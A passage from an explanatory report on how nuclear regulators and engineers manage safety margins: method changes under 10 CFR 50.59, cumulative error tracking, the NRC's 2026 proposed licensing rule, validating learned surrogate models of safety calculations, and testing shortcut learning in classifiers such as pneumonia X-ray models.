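| Switch to a method approved only for a different application | Any | Yes |

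The second row is for small differences, such as those from rounding or a different computer. Several of them could still add up, because each comparison starts from the current safety analysis report, which the operator updates after each change.

#### Inputs and methods

The rule on departures covers methods, and other criteria cover inputs such as a flow rate or a tank's volume. But an input counts as part of the method if the method prescribes how to choose a conservative value for it, or if the NRC accepted the method because that value was conservative. One of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples is the assumption that decay heat is 120% of a 1971 standard.

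Suppose an approved method tells analysts to assume that a pump delivers 10% less than its measured flow, but a plant's analyst assumed 15%. Reducing the 15% to 10% would change an input, while reducing it further to 5% would change the method. An operator without a record of why the analyst chose 15% may not know which criteria apply.

### Borrowing a method from another plant

Switching to an approved method is the only way in the table to gain a substantial margin without a new review, so the meaning of "approved for the intended application" matters a great deal. NRC staff and the Nuclear Energy Institute argued about it while writing the guidance (McKenna 1999, *Summary of November 2, 1999, Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute*).

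The staff at first wanted operators to use only methods that the NRC had approved generically. When it approves a method for a single plant, its reviewers look only at what that plant needs, and their report may not mention other limitations. The staff gave several examples of how this could mislead a second operator:

- The first plant's licence does not require an analysis of a broken feedwater pipe, so nobody checked whether the method can handle one. The second plant has to analyse that accident.
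- The reviewers accepted an optimistic heat-transfer formula because other parts of the first plant's analysis were cautious enough to compensate. The second plant uses the formula without those parts.
- Water flows up through a region beside the core in one reactor and down through it in the other. The second operator makes a simple change to the model and cannot tell whether the approval still applies.

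The heat-transfer example shows how hidden conservatism can make an approval misleading. The approval depended on caution elsewhere, and nobody recorded that it did.

The industry wanted operators to be responsible for checking whether a method suited their plant. The staff replied that some operators had recently misused general-purpose reactor codes because they did not understand the codes' limitations. The Nuclear Energy Institute pointed out that this could have happened with generic approval too. The staff agreed, but thought mistakes were less likely when reviewers had written down the range of uses they were approving.

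By the end of the meeting, the staff was willing to consider methods approved for other plants, under strict conditions. The operator would need qualified users and would have to identify and meet every condition of the original approval. It could not combine favourable parts of different approved methods or adopt another plant's more lenient assumptions, such as outside power remaining available during the accident.

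### What Regulatory Guide 1.187 corrected

The NRC endorsed the industry's guidelines in November 2000 through Regulatory Guide 1.187. Almost two decades later, it revised the guide because one of the industry's examples could be read as a loophole. According to the example, a revised method was not a departure if its results were essentially the same as, or more conservative than, those of either its previous revision or another method the NRC had accepted.

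Suppose the plant's current method gives a containment pressure of 45 psig, a method the NRC has accepted elsewhere gives 40 psig, and a revision of the accepted method gives 42 psig. On a literal reading of the example, the operator could adopt the revision without approval, because 42 psig is more conservative than 40 psig. The operator would then gain 3 psi over the current method, even though the NRC had never reviewed the revision.

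The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2019) explains that the example merged two separate provisions. If the operator treats the revision as a changed element, it must compare the results with those of the method in its own safety analysis report. Since 42 psig is below 45 psig, the change needs approval. If the operator treats the revision as another method, its results don't matter and the NRC must have approved it for that application. NRC staff also warned in the 2016 draft that the "previous revision" of a method might not be the one the safety analysis report describes.

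The staff had seen the need for this correction while reviewing the lessons of San Onofre, a Californian plant that closed after tubes in its new steam generators wore out early. The 2019 guide also corrected the advice on changes that could cause a new type of accident. Operators could have read the old advice as letting them ignore a new accident if the safety analysis report already included a more severe one. The NRC explained that the more severe accident covers the new one only if the two are related. For example, the analysis of a break in a large pipe can cover a break in a smaller pipe in the same area, but not an accident that affects the plant in a different way.

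### Counting changes in both directions

An approved method continues to change as its developers fix errors and improve models. For emergency core cooling, 10 CFR 50.46 requires operators to estimate how each change or error affects the calculated peak cladding temperature, and to report the effects to the NRC at least once a year. Changes and errors are significant if any one of them moves the temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C), or if the absolute values of their accumulated effects add up to more than that. The operator must report significant changes or errors within 30 days and propose a schedule for a reanalysis or other action.

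Adding absolute sizes prevents gains from cancelling errors. Suppose an operator corrects an error that had made the calculated peak temperature 30 °F too low, then adopts a model improvement that lowers it by 25 °F. The calculated margin shrinks by only 5 °F, but the method is now noticeably different from the one the NRC accepted. The absolute sizes of the two changes add up to 55 °F, so the operator must report them within 30 days.

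The 50 °F threshold applies to how much the method has changed and doesn't show whether the plant is safe. In the Westinghouse licensing calculation described earlier, the peak was 2,176 °F, 24 °F below the limit. Correcting an error that had lowered the calculated peak by 30 °F would put it over the limit, even though the correction is smaller than the threshold. For such cases the regulation separately requires the operator to propose immediate steps to comply. Operators therefore need to track both the sum of the absolute changes and the remaining margin.

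### Using the same margin twice

The 50 °F rule covers one temperature in one kind of accident, so operators have to set up their own records for most other quantities. The Safety Case Forum warns that people can claim the same conservatism against several problems without noticing.

The Forum's worker has a calculated dose of 60 mSv, which is 45 mSv above the best estimate. Suppose three engineers each find a problem that adds 20 mSv to the best estimate, and each argues that the existing conservatism covers it. Each is right about their own problem taken alone, but the three together add 60 mSv, so a shared record would show that the third claim fails (illustrative figures).

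| Problem | Added dose | Conservatism left |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | 45 mSv |
| Filter leaks more than the analyst assumed | 20 mSv | 25 mSv |
| Containers hold more material | 20 mSv | 5 mSv |
| Workers take longer to leave | 20 mSv | −15 mSv |

The best estimate is now 75 mSv, although the safety case still gives 60 mSv as a cautious figure. Adding the problems' effects on the dose assumes that the problems do not interact. If they multiply the dose instead, as more material and a longer exposure would, the conservatism is used up sooner.

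Operators may raise a reactor's power, extend its life and keep fuel in it longer, and show separately that each change is acceptable. The Nuclear Energy Agency proposed a way to assess the combined effect as part of its Safety Margins Action Plan (final report 2007). Analysts list the possible accident sequences, calculate the chance of exceeding the limit in each one, multiply that by the sequence's frequency, and add up the results.

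A single sequence shows why this matters. Suppose the peak cladding temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,750 °F and a standard deviation of 150 °F, and the limit is 2,200 °F. Two plant changes each raise the mean by 75 °F.

| Plant | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of passing 2,200 °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,750 °F | 1,997 °F | 0.13% |
| With either change | 1,825 °F | 2,072 °F | 0.6% |
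| With both changes | 1,900 °F | 2,147 °F | 2.3% |

The 95th percentile stays below the limit throughout, so an analysis based on it would pass each time. But together the two changes make the temperature 17 times more likely to exceed the limit, and an operator who tracked only whether the analysis passed would not notice the increase.

A US industry bulletin nevertheless advised operators to end their formal margin management programmes. These programmes cost money, and a good engineering department may be able to track margins without one. But evaluations under 10 CFR 50.59 are not a substitute, because they mostly consider one proposed change at a time. An operator who ends the programme should at least keep a list like the one for the worker's dose, and require engineers to check it before they claim a conservatism.

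### Whether to use hidden margin

The case for removing hidden conservatism is that it wastes money, distorts priorities and creates risky extra work, as described earlier. The approval process can add to this harm. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, before the 1999 revision some operators withdrew beneficial changes once they learned that the NRC would have to review them.

The main argument for keeping some conservatism is that it may compensate for errors nobody has found yet. Canadian nuclear engineers call later findings that weaken an accepted safety analysis "discoveries". In Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, a loss of coolant from the fuel channels raises the reactor's power until the shutdown systems act, and researchers found that older computer codes had underestimated this effect. Conservatism elsewhere in the analyses helped compensate for such errors.

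But it did not cover all of them. In 1993, engineers realised that a large pipe break could also move the fuel inside the channels and add to the power surge, so Ontario Hydro had to run its Bruce reactors at reduced power. Hidden conservatism is unreliable protection because nobody has chosen its size or checked that it applies to the quantity an error affects. For instance, overestimating how much radioactivity escapes does not protect the cladding in an accident that runs hotter than predicted.

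A better solution is to replace hidden conservatism with an explicit reserve, like the administrative margin in criticality safety. Past errors can help set its size. If an operator's annual reports under 10 CFR 50.46 showed that the largest upward correction in 20 years was 90 °F, the operator might keep a reserve of at least 100 °F and use only the margin beyond that. The reserve could still be too small, because the next error may be larger than any before it. But engineers would know the reserve's size and would need approval to use it.

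### Pressure for less conservative regulation

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The order gave the agency nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*.

Britain moved in the same direction. In November 2025, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that complex and overly cautious regulation was making nuclear projects slower and more expensive. The government accepted its 47 recommendations in principle, though environmental groups objected, most strongly to the proposals on wildlife protection. The taskforce also wanted a more proportionate approach to the legal duty to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable",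 a duty that affects how much caution operators build into a safety case.

#### The proposed US rule

In July 2026, the NRC proposed a rule of more than 550 pages on reactor licensing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC (2026)). The agency expects the rule to save $1.86 billion for itself and the industry, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year. These figures cover the whole rule, so they don't measure the value of a less conservative safety analysis.

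The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would change 10 CFR 50.59 in two ways. The first would let operators make method changes without prior approval, even those that now count as departures, if they adopt an acceptable programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The NRC would then review an operator's process for establishing a model's credibility rather than each model, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

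This would remove an obstacle, because operators today may need a licence amendment to use a more accurate method. It would also remove the check that stops an operator from recalculating to create margin and then using that margin. A good programme makes errors less likely, but approving it does not show that a particular model is right. Much would depend on whether inspectors regularly compared the old and new results and checked how the operator had used the difference.

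The second change would let operators use calculated risk to show that a modification to the plant has only a minimal effect. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent technical advisers, gives the thresholds. A modification could increase the core damage frequency by up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, provided the plant's total stayed below 10⁻⁴ a year. The thresholds for a large early release of radioactivity would be ten times lower.

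A plant that started at 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year could in principle make about 160 modifications just under the threshold before it reached the limit on total risk. Its calculated risk would then be five times as high as at the start. The limit on the total would therefore be the main control on cumulative risk, but it would work only if the operator kept the risk model up to date. The operator would also have to maintain adequate safety margins and independent layers of protection.

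Draft guidance issued with the rule links the amount of conservatism to how often an accident is likely to start. Analysts would use traditional conservative methods for events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. For rarer events, down to once in a million reactor-years, they would use best estimates, evaluate the key uncertainties and look for cliff edges. They would classify each event by the upper 95% confidence bound on its frequency, so doubt about the frequency would lead to a more cautious analysis.

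#### Support and criticism

The Advisory Committee supports the proposal overall, including "justified reduction in the excessive conservatism" of prescriptive rules. But it warns that removing those rules could introduce new safety vulnerabilities, and that the breadth and speed of the work could produce contradictions. For example, the draft guidance assumes that any reactor that meets the main licensing regulations has adequate layers of protection. The committee accepts this assumption for large water-cooled reactors, which the regulations were written for, but not automatically for new designs that use other coolants and have little operating experience. Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a US think tank, also asked the NRC to avoid contradictions and keep adequate guardrails.

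The NRC has already completed a related rule that lets companies support a commercial licence application with tests and analyses from reactors that the energy and defence departments have demonstrated. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected more broadly, fearing that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight and lower safety standards. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added text to confirm that its standards had not changed.

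Applicants must also identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Identifying these differences is the same check as comparing a new case with the range in which a method was tested, so the rule is sound if reviewers have the time and expertise to enforce it.

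Critics have reason to doubt that they will. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The NRC also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

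National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that new hearing rules expedite legal challenges to some power increases, including those based on more accurate flow meters. The flow-meter increases suit a quick review because the operator has measured the uncertainty it is removing. A new method that gains margin by changing several assumptions at once takes more work to check.

Nieh said in July that the commissioners would consider a final licensing rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Until a new rule takes effect, an operator whose revised calculation lowers the containment pressure from 45 to 40 psig still has to get approval before using it.

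## Learned models that replace a safety calculation

A learned surrogate is a model trained on the outputs of a slower calculation, its parent, and used in the parent's place. Engineers use one when the parent is too slow for the number of runs they need. Some probabilistic studies of reactors, for example, have to simulate tens of thousands of possible accidents (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*).

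Validating the parent code does not validate the surrogate. Experiments measure how far the parent is from reality, but held-out cases, which are parent runs that the developers kept out of the training, measure only how far the surrogate is from the parent. Even a perfect copy would reproduce the parent's mistakes. For example, the reactor code with the wrongly coded heat-transfer formula would have passed its error of up to 160 °F on to any surrogate, and comparing the two would not have revealed it. A surrogate also copies its parent's hidden conservatism, and its users are one step further from anyone who might remember the reason for it.

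### Adding the surrogate's error

Suppose engineers validate a reactor code and find that they must add 100 °C to its best estimate of peak cladding temperature to get a 95/95 bound. They then train a surrogate to copy the code's best estimate. On held-out cases, the 95/95 bound on how far the surrogate fell below the code's estimate was 40 °C. For a new arrangement of fuel, the surrogate predicts 1,050 °C. These temperatures are illustrative.

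| Item | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Surrogate's prediction | 1,050 °C |
| Allowance for the parent's error | + 100 °C |
| Bound if the surrogate were a perfect copy | 1,150 °C |
| Allowance for the surrogate's error | + 40 °C |
| Total | 1,190 °C |
| Acceptance limit | 1,204 °C |
| **Remaining margin** | **14 °C** |

If the parent itself had given 1,050 °C, the margin would have been 54 °C. The faster calculation therefore costs three-quarters of the margin.

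The total of 1,190 °C is also weaker than a 95/95 bound. The parent's allowance may be too small in 5% of cases, and the surrogate's in a different 5%, so the total may be too low in up to 10%. Each allowance also has up to a 5% chance of covering less than 95% of cases, so the chance that at least one does may be as high as 10%. Without further information, the engineer can claim only 90% coverage with 90% confidence.

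One remedy is to make each allowance a 97.5/97.5 bound, so that the two together still guarantee 95/95. By Wilks's rule, this takes 146 cases for each allowance instead of 59, and the allowances will usually be larger.

The other remedy is to show that the two errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. Large errors of both kinds would then seldom coincide, and the combined allowance would be √(100² + 40²), or about 108 °C. This would lower the total to 1,158 °C and leave a margin of 46 °C. But independence is a strong claim for a surrogate. Jeong and colleagues found that an early version of their surrogate under-predicted rising temperatures and pressures at most time steps, which suggests that a surrogate may err on the unsafe side just when the accident is getting worse. An engineer claiming the 46 °C margin should first plot the surrogate's error against the parent's temperature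 and check that the error does not grow near the limit.

### Bounding the error with held-out cases

Some models estimate the error in their own predictions. Mukhopadhaya built aerodynamic databases with Gaussian processes, a statistical method of fitting curves, partly because they provide this estimate directly. But a 90% interval based on a model's own variance is not guaranteed to contain 90% of the true values, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) points out for the swelling of reactor materials.

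Split conformal prediction bounds the error of any model from held-out cases, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other distribution. In its one-sided form, it works as follows:

1. Divide the parent's runs at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the surrogate on the first set and freeze it.
3. For each of the *n* calibration cases, calculate how far the surrogate fell below the parent, and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
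4. Multiply *n* + 1 by the target coverage, round up, and take the error with that rank.
5. Add this error to every new prediction.

With 59 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the rank is 60 × 0.95 = 57. The error of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 60 positions before, between or after the 59 sorted errors, so it has a 57 in 60 (95%) chance of being no larger than the 57th smallest.

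The 95/95 rule takes the largest of the 59 errors instead. The first row of the table is illustrative.

| | 57th smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 28 °C | 40 °C |
| Coverage of new cases, averaged over many calibration sets | 95% | 98% |
| Chance that one calibration set gives at least 95% coverage | 57% | 95% |
| Chance that it gives less than 90% coverage | 6% | 0.2% |

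*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows that coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a beta distribution, and the lower rows follow from this result. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The bound from the one set the engineer did draw has a 43% chance of covering less than 95% of new cases. Entering the 28 °C in the budget as a 95/95 bound would confuse the two guarantees and add 12 °C of unjustified margin.

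The distinction matters less with more data. With 1,000 calibration cases, the conformal bound would usually cover between 93.6% and 96.3% of new cases. However, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues note that even a large data set can leave few cases per region when the error varies between regions and each needs its own bound. An engineer with 1,000 cases spread evenly over 20 sizes of pipe break has only 50 for each size, too few for a 95/95 bound. The researchers propose stating the probability that the bound from a single calibration set reaches the target coverage, a kind of guarantee regulators already know from 95/95 bounds.

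### When the new cases are different

Both rules assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. The technical condition is exchangeability, which *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) states for conformal prediction. It means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability distribution.

Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, measured what can happen when it fails. The critical heat flux is the rate of heating at which boiling water stops cooling a surface well and the surface temperature can jump. Engineers predict it with formulas and lookup tables based on experiments. Furlong and colleagues trained neural networks to replace or correct these methods, using 24,320 measurements, all taken with water flowing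 up a single, evenly heated tube. They used the networks in a reactor cooling code to predict the results of 4,863 experiments on bundles of rods, which resemble real fuel. The table gives the median error.

| Method | Held-out tubes | Rod bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% |
| Network that corrects the table, local inputs | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| Network that corrects the table, plus heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% |
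| Network alone, plus heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% |

The network in the third row had the lowest median error of the six on the tubes, but only the fifth lowest on the bundles. An error allowance of 25% would have covered 94.1% of the tube cases and 57% of the bundle cases. More tube data would not have revealed this drop in coverage, because testing on more held-out tubes only makes the estimate for tubes more precise.

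Some of the networks' extra error may come from the cooling code, which calculated the water conditions inside each bundle. Most of the networks still did better than the older methods. All the methods tended to predict a critical heat flux that was too low, which is the cautious direction. The study supports using some of these networks in rod bundles, but with an error allowance based on bundle tests.

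Engineers can also break exchangeability by using a surrogate to search for the best design. Suppose a designer searches 1,000 fuel arrangements for the coolest one. The parent would give 1,180 °C for all of them, and the surrogate's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 °C. On average, the lowest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 1,115 °C, which is 65 °C too low. The 40 °C allowance does not cover this error, because the search selects the surrogate's worst under-prediction. The designer should rerun the selected arrangement with the parent before claiming any margin for it.

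### Range checks for trained models

A trained model has a tested range like any other method, but it often has more inputs and no equations that a reviewer can read. It will also return a smooth, plausible answer for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Engineers have several automatic checks for such inputs, but each can miss some of them.

| Check | What it can find | How it can fail |
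|---|---|---|
| Compare each input with its lowest and highest training values | A single extreme input | Misses new combinations of ordinary values |
| Test whether the case lies inside the convex hull, the tightest shape without dents around the training points | New combinations at the edge of the data | The hull may have large empty regions inside it |
| Measure the distance to the nearest training case | Empty regions | Depends on how the engineer scales the inputs |
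| Measure how far the surrogate's predictions lie from the training data | Predictions that drift into unfamiliar conditions | A wrong prediction may look familiar |
| Leave a whole region out of training, then test there | Growth of the error outside the data | The region may happen to be easy |

In Furlong and colleagues' study, 67% of the bundle cases passed the first check. For the networks with local inputs, 49% also lay inside the hull, compared with 36% for the networks with heated length. The typical distance from a bundle case to the nearest tube measurement was 0.692 in standardised units, 29 times the typical spacing between the tube measurements (0.024).

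The input that contributed most to this distance had changed meaning. The "heated equivalent diameter" of a tube is the tube's diameter, but for a rod bundle, engineers calculate it from the shape of the gap between the rods. A case could therefore pass every numerical check on this input even though the number describes something different. Only someone who knows how each input was defined in training can find such a problem, so the surrogate's documentation should list the definitions next to the ranges.

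Developers often split their data at random, which puts near neighbours of every test case in the training set and so doesn't test how the model performs in gaps in the data. *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders* (2025) describes a harder test that divided 2,700 optimised structures in twelve ways, each time leaving particular loading positions or angles out of the training set. The less training data a region had, the larger the model's errors there. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026), a study of changing metal alloys, reports errors below 5% over the period covered by training and up to 15–20% beyond it.

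Another option, used in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026), is to push one input at a time past its training maximum, in steps, and plot the error. The results can be falsely reassuring. The surrogate models for flexible robots in *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) became more accurate slightly outside the training range, because the larger input values made some robots stiffer, so they moved less and were easier to predict. Engineers should therefore compare the surrogate's error with the difficulty of the cases, for example by testing a very simple model on the same cases.

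When a check on a learned model fails, the safest response is to run the full calculation it replaces. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) applies this to models that predict the stability of the hot gas in fusion reactors, using an alarm that sends unfamiliar cases to the physics code. One surrogate trained on different data ranked new cases in reverse order of stability, but the alarm flagged them as unfamiliar. Without the alarm, a designer using that ranking would have chosen the least stable ones.

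### A surrogate for a reactor accident

Jeong and colleagues tested such an arrangement on a full accident, a total loss of the water that cools a Korean reactor's safety equipment. The parent code was MAAP, which simulates severe accidents. They took 11,000 MAAP runs from an earlier study, covering different equipment failures and operator actions, and kept 1,100 of them for testing. The surrogate predicts ten temperatures, pressures and water levels in 15-minute steps over three days.

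At each step, the model uses its own earlier predictions as inputs, so its errors accumulate. When the researchers gave it the correct values before every step, its average error was 0.3% of each quantity's range. When it relied on its own predictions, as it would in use, the error was nearly nine times as large. Reporting only the first figure would therefore understate the error in use.

The surrogate still predicted the median accident well, but over four training runs it failed on an average of 3.8% of the test accidents, meaning that a flat line at each quantity's average would have had a smaller squared error. The researchers measured how far the surrogate's predictions strayed from the training data, accepted only the closest 37%, and sent the other 63% to MAAP. None of the accepted predictions failed. For one version of the surrogate, 202 accepted cases without a failure gave a 95%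 upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate. The researchers call this bound nominal because they had chosen the cut-off using the same accidents.

The screen worked much less well for the temperature of the steam leaving the core, which is the quantity an engineer would care about. Among the accepted predictions, 8.8% broke a tolerance on this temperature. In these cases, the peak was wrong by more than 100 °C, the temperature passed 1,204 °C more than an hour too early or too late, or it passed 1,204 °C in only one of the two calculations. The distance measure was hardly better than chance at identifying these cases. A screen that finds predictions with a poor overall fit may therefore miss errors in the one value that has a limit, so developers should test the screen on that value.

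The surrogate also depends on MAAP for some of its inputs. It uses the times when pumps and sprays start and stop, and some of those times came from the MAAP run it was meant to replace. When the researchers froze these inputs at their initial values, an earlier version of the model failed on most accidents. They recommend the surrogate for choosing which accidents to study, but say it is unsuitable for establishing safety margins. They do not claim that it works for other accidents, plants or codes.

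### ACAS Xu

Engineers had faced the same questions earlier in aviation. ACAS Xu issues advisories to unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The five possible advisories are no turn and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advisory in advance for millions of situations and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers.

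In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained neural networks to copy an early version of the table. The networks were about a thousand times smaller than the table and performed slightly better in simulated encounters, so the replacement looked safe based on simulation alone.

Simulations test only some of the possible situations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that either proves that a network obeys a rule for every input in a region or finds an input that breaks it. They applied it to the 45 small networks in the system. It proved that networks obeyed several rules, but also found violations. Under one rule, if the other aircraft was far above or below and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network had to keep that advisory or cancel it. Reluplex found an input for which the network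 did neither.

Each of these rules concerned a single piece of advice, but a collision results from a sequence of them. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate response to the advice, and another aircraft that flew straight, all of which favoured the networks, but they still found encounters that ended in a collision. The networks were an early research prototype. Bak and Tran did not analyse the original table, so their result does not show how many of these collisions were caused by copying it.

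In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a compromise in which an aircraft would use the networks wherever a proof showed that their advice was consistent with the table, and would carry the relevant parts of the table for everywhere else. This uses more memory than the networks alone. Engineers can divide up the whole range in advance because the table covers every situation the system is designed for. Reactor engineers have no such table, so they have to decide case by case when to run the parent calculation.

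### What regulators ask for

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a procedure for AI models that support decisions about drugs. As the law firm Faegre Drinker notes, the procedure has seven risk-based steps for establishing the credibility of a model's output for a specific use. The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and still marked it "not for implementation" in March 2026.

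In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to identify the trial participants who can safely go home instead of staying under observation. The company would:

1. define the question, which is who can go home
2. define the context of use, including any other evidence that will inform the decision
3. assess the model risk
4. plan how to establish the model's credibility, including the data and performance measures
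5. carry out the plan
6. document the results and any departures from the plan
7. decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Step 3 uses model influence and decision consequence, the same two factors as the FDA's guidance on physics-based models. Both are high here if the model alone decides who goes home. If the model proves inadequate at step 7, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as a blood test. It can also collect more data, add safeguards, change the model or abandon it. The draft also covers maintenance, since a learned model's performance can change when its developers retrain it or its inputs drift.

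The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published non-binding joint principles in September 2024, titled *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators expect developers to start from existing nuclear safety practice and to consider both the consequences of a failure and how much the AI system does without human involvement. They also want the surrounding system designed so that a failure of the AI part does not cause the plant to fail. A surrogate that hands doubtful cases to a validated code fits this principle, provided someone has tested the alarm that flags those cases as carefully as the surrogate itself.

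The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has dealt with surrogates more directly. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data represent them, and monitor whether the model stays within them. Two further objectives for surrogates are to record the reference model's accuracy and to identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened them for comment until February 2026.

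None of the three documents sets a numerical limit on a surrogate's error, so the applicant has to propose and defend one. In the reactor example, EASA's two objectives would require the applicant to list the parent's 100 °C allowance and the surrogate's 40 °C allowance separately. If engineers later validated the parent more closely or retrained the surrogate, they would then know which allowance to change.

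## Testing the shortcuts a learned system relies on

Engineers can check a learned surrogate by running the calculation it approximates, but many trained systems do not approximate an existing calculation. For example, developers train a network to recognise pneumonia using X-rays that already have a diagnosis. Training favours whatever image features predict that diagnosis, including some that may have nothing to do with the lungs.

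A learned shortcut is a correlation that a trained system relies on to make decisions but that may not hold outside its development data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formulation of the idea. One of its examples is a network that recognises cows in fields but not on a beach, because most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass.

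Like an engineer's simplified method, a learned shortcut works over a limited range. The ceiling-jet formula works under open ceilings, and grass helps an image classifier recognize cows in farm photographs. An engineer chose the formula, and its equation shows what it leaves out. But nobody chose grass as a cue, recorded where it works, or made sure its errors were on the safe side, so the same shortcut can be conservative for some cases and optimistic for others.

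### A classifier that reads only a marker

Suppose a metal marker appears on 90% of a hospital's X-rays of diseased patients and 10% of its X-rays of healthy patients, perhaps because the sickest patients go to a particular machine. One classifier uses only the marker, labeling marked images diseased and unmarked images healthy. Another uses the lungs and is right 90% of the time for both diseased and healthy patients, with or without the marker. The table shows how many of 1,000 test images each classifier gets right if half the patients are diseased.

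| Group | Images | Marker reader | Lung reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with marker | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Healthy, no marker | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Diseased, no marker | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Healthy, with marker | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| **Total correct** | **1,000** | **900** | **900** |

Both score 90%, but the marker reader gets every conflicting case wrong. The average hides this because only a tenth of the images are conflicting cases. The worse system can even have the higher average. A classifier that is right on 99% of the agreeing cases and 50% of the conflicting ones scores 94%, which is higher than the lung reader's score. Testing on a random held-out tenth of the data does not help, since the marker is just as informative there.

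At a second hospital, the marker might appear on 30% of images regardless of disease. A classifier that relies only on the marker would then detect 30% of the diseased patients and clear 70% of the healthy ones. These two rates average 50%, the same as guessing, however common the marker is. Overall accuracy is also 50% if half the patients are diseased, but it can be much higher when disease is rare. If 1% of patients were diseased and 10% of images had the marker, the classifier would be right 89% of the time but miss 90% of the diseased patients.

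To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on conflicting cases is below 1%, a developer needs to test 299 such cases without an error, by the formula for tests without failures. A random sample would need about 2,990 images to include that many. Making the same claim separately for diseased patients without the marker, for whom errors are most dangerous, would take about 5,980 images. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 cases right. A developer who wants to allow one error needs to plan for 473 conflicting cases from the start.

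### Pneumonia or hospital?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a real case of this problem. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

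A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A model that does better on a mixture than on either part must be getting some of its score from telling the parts apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861.

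The network scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had supplied none of the training images. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases and its patients were all outpatients, so this drop could have several causes. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
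|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the internal score rose and the external score fell. A developer who looked only at the internal score would have chosen the training set with the lowest external score of the three.

### The test procedure

1. List the cues that could stand in for the truth.
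2. Collect cases in which each cue conflicts with the truth, and score them separately.
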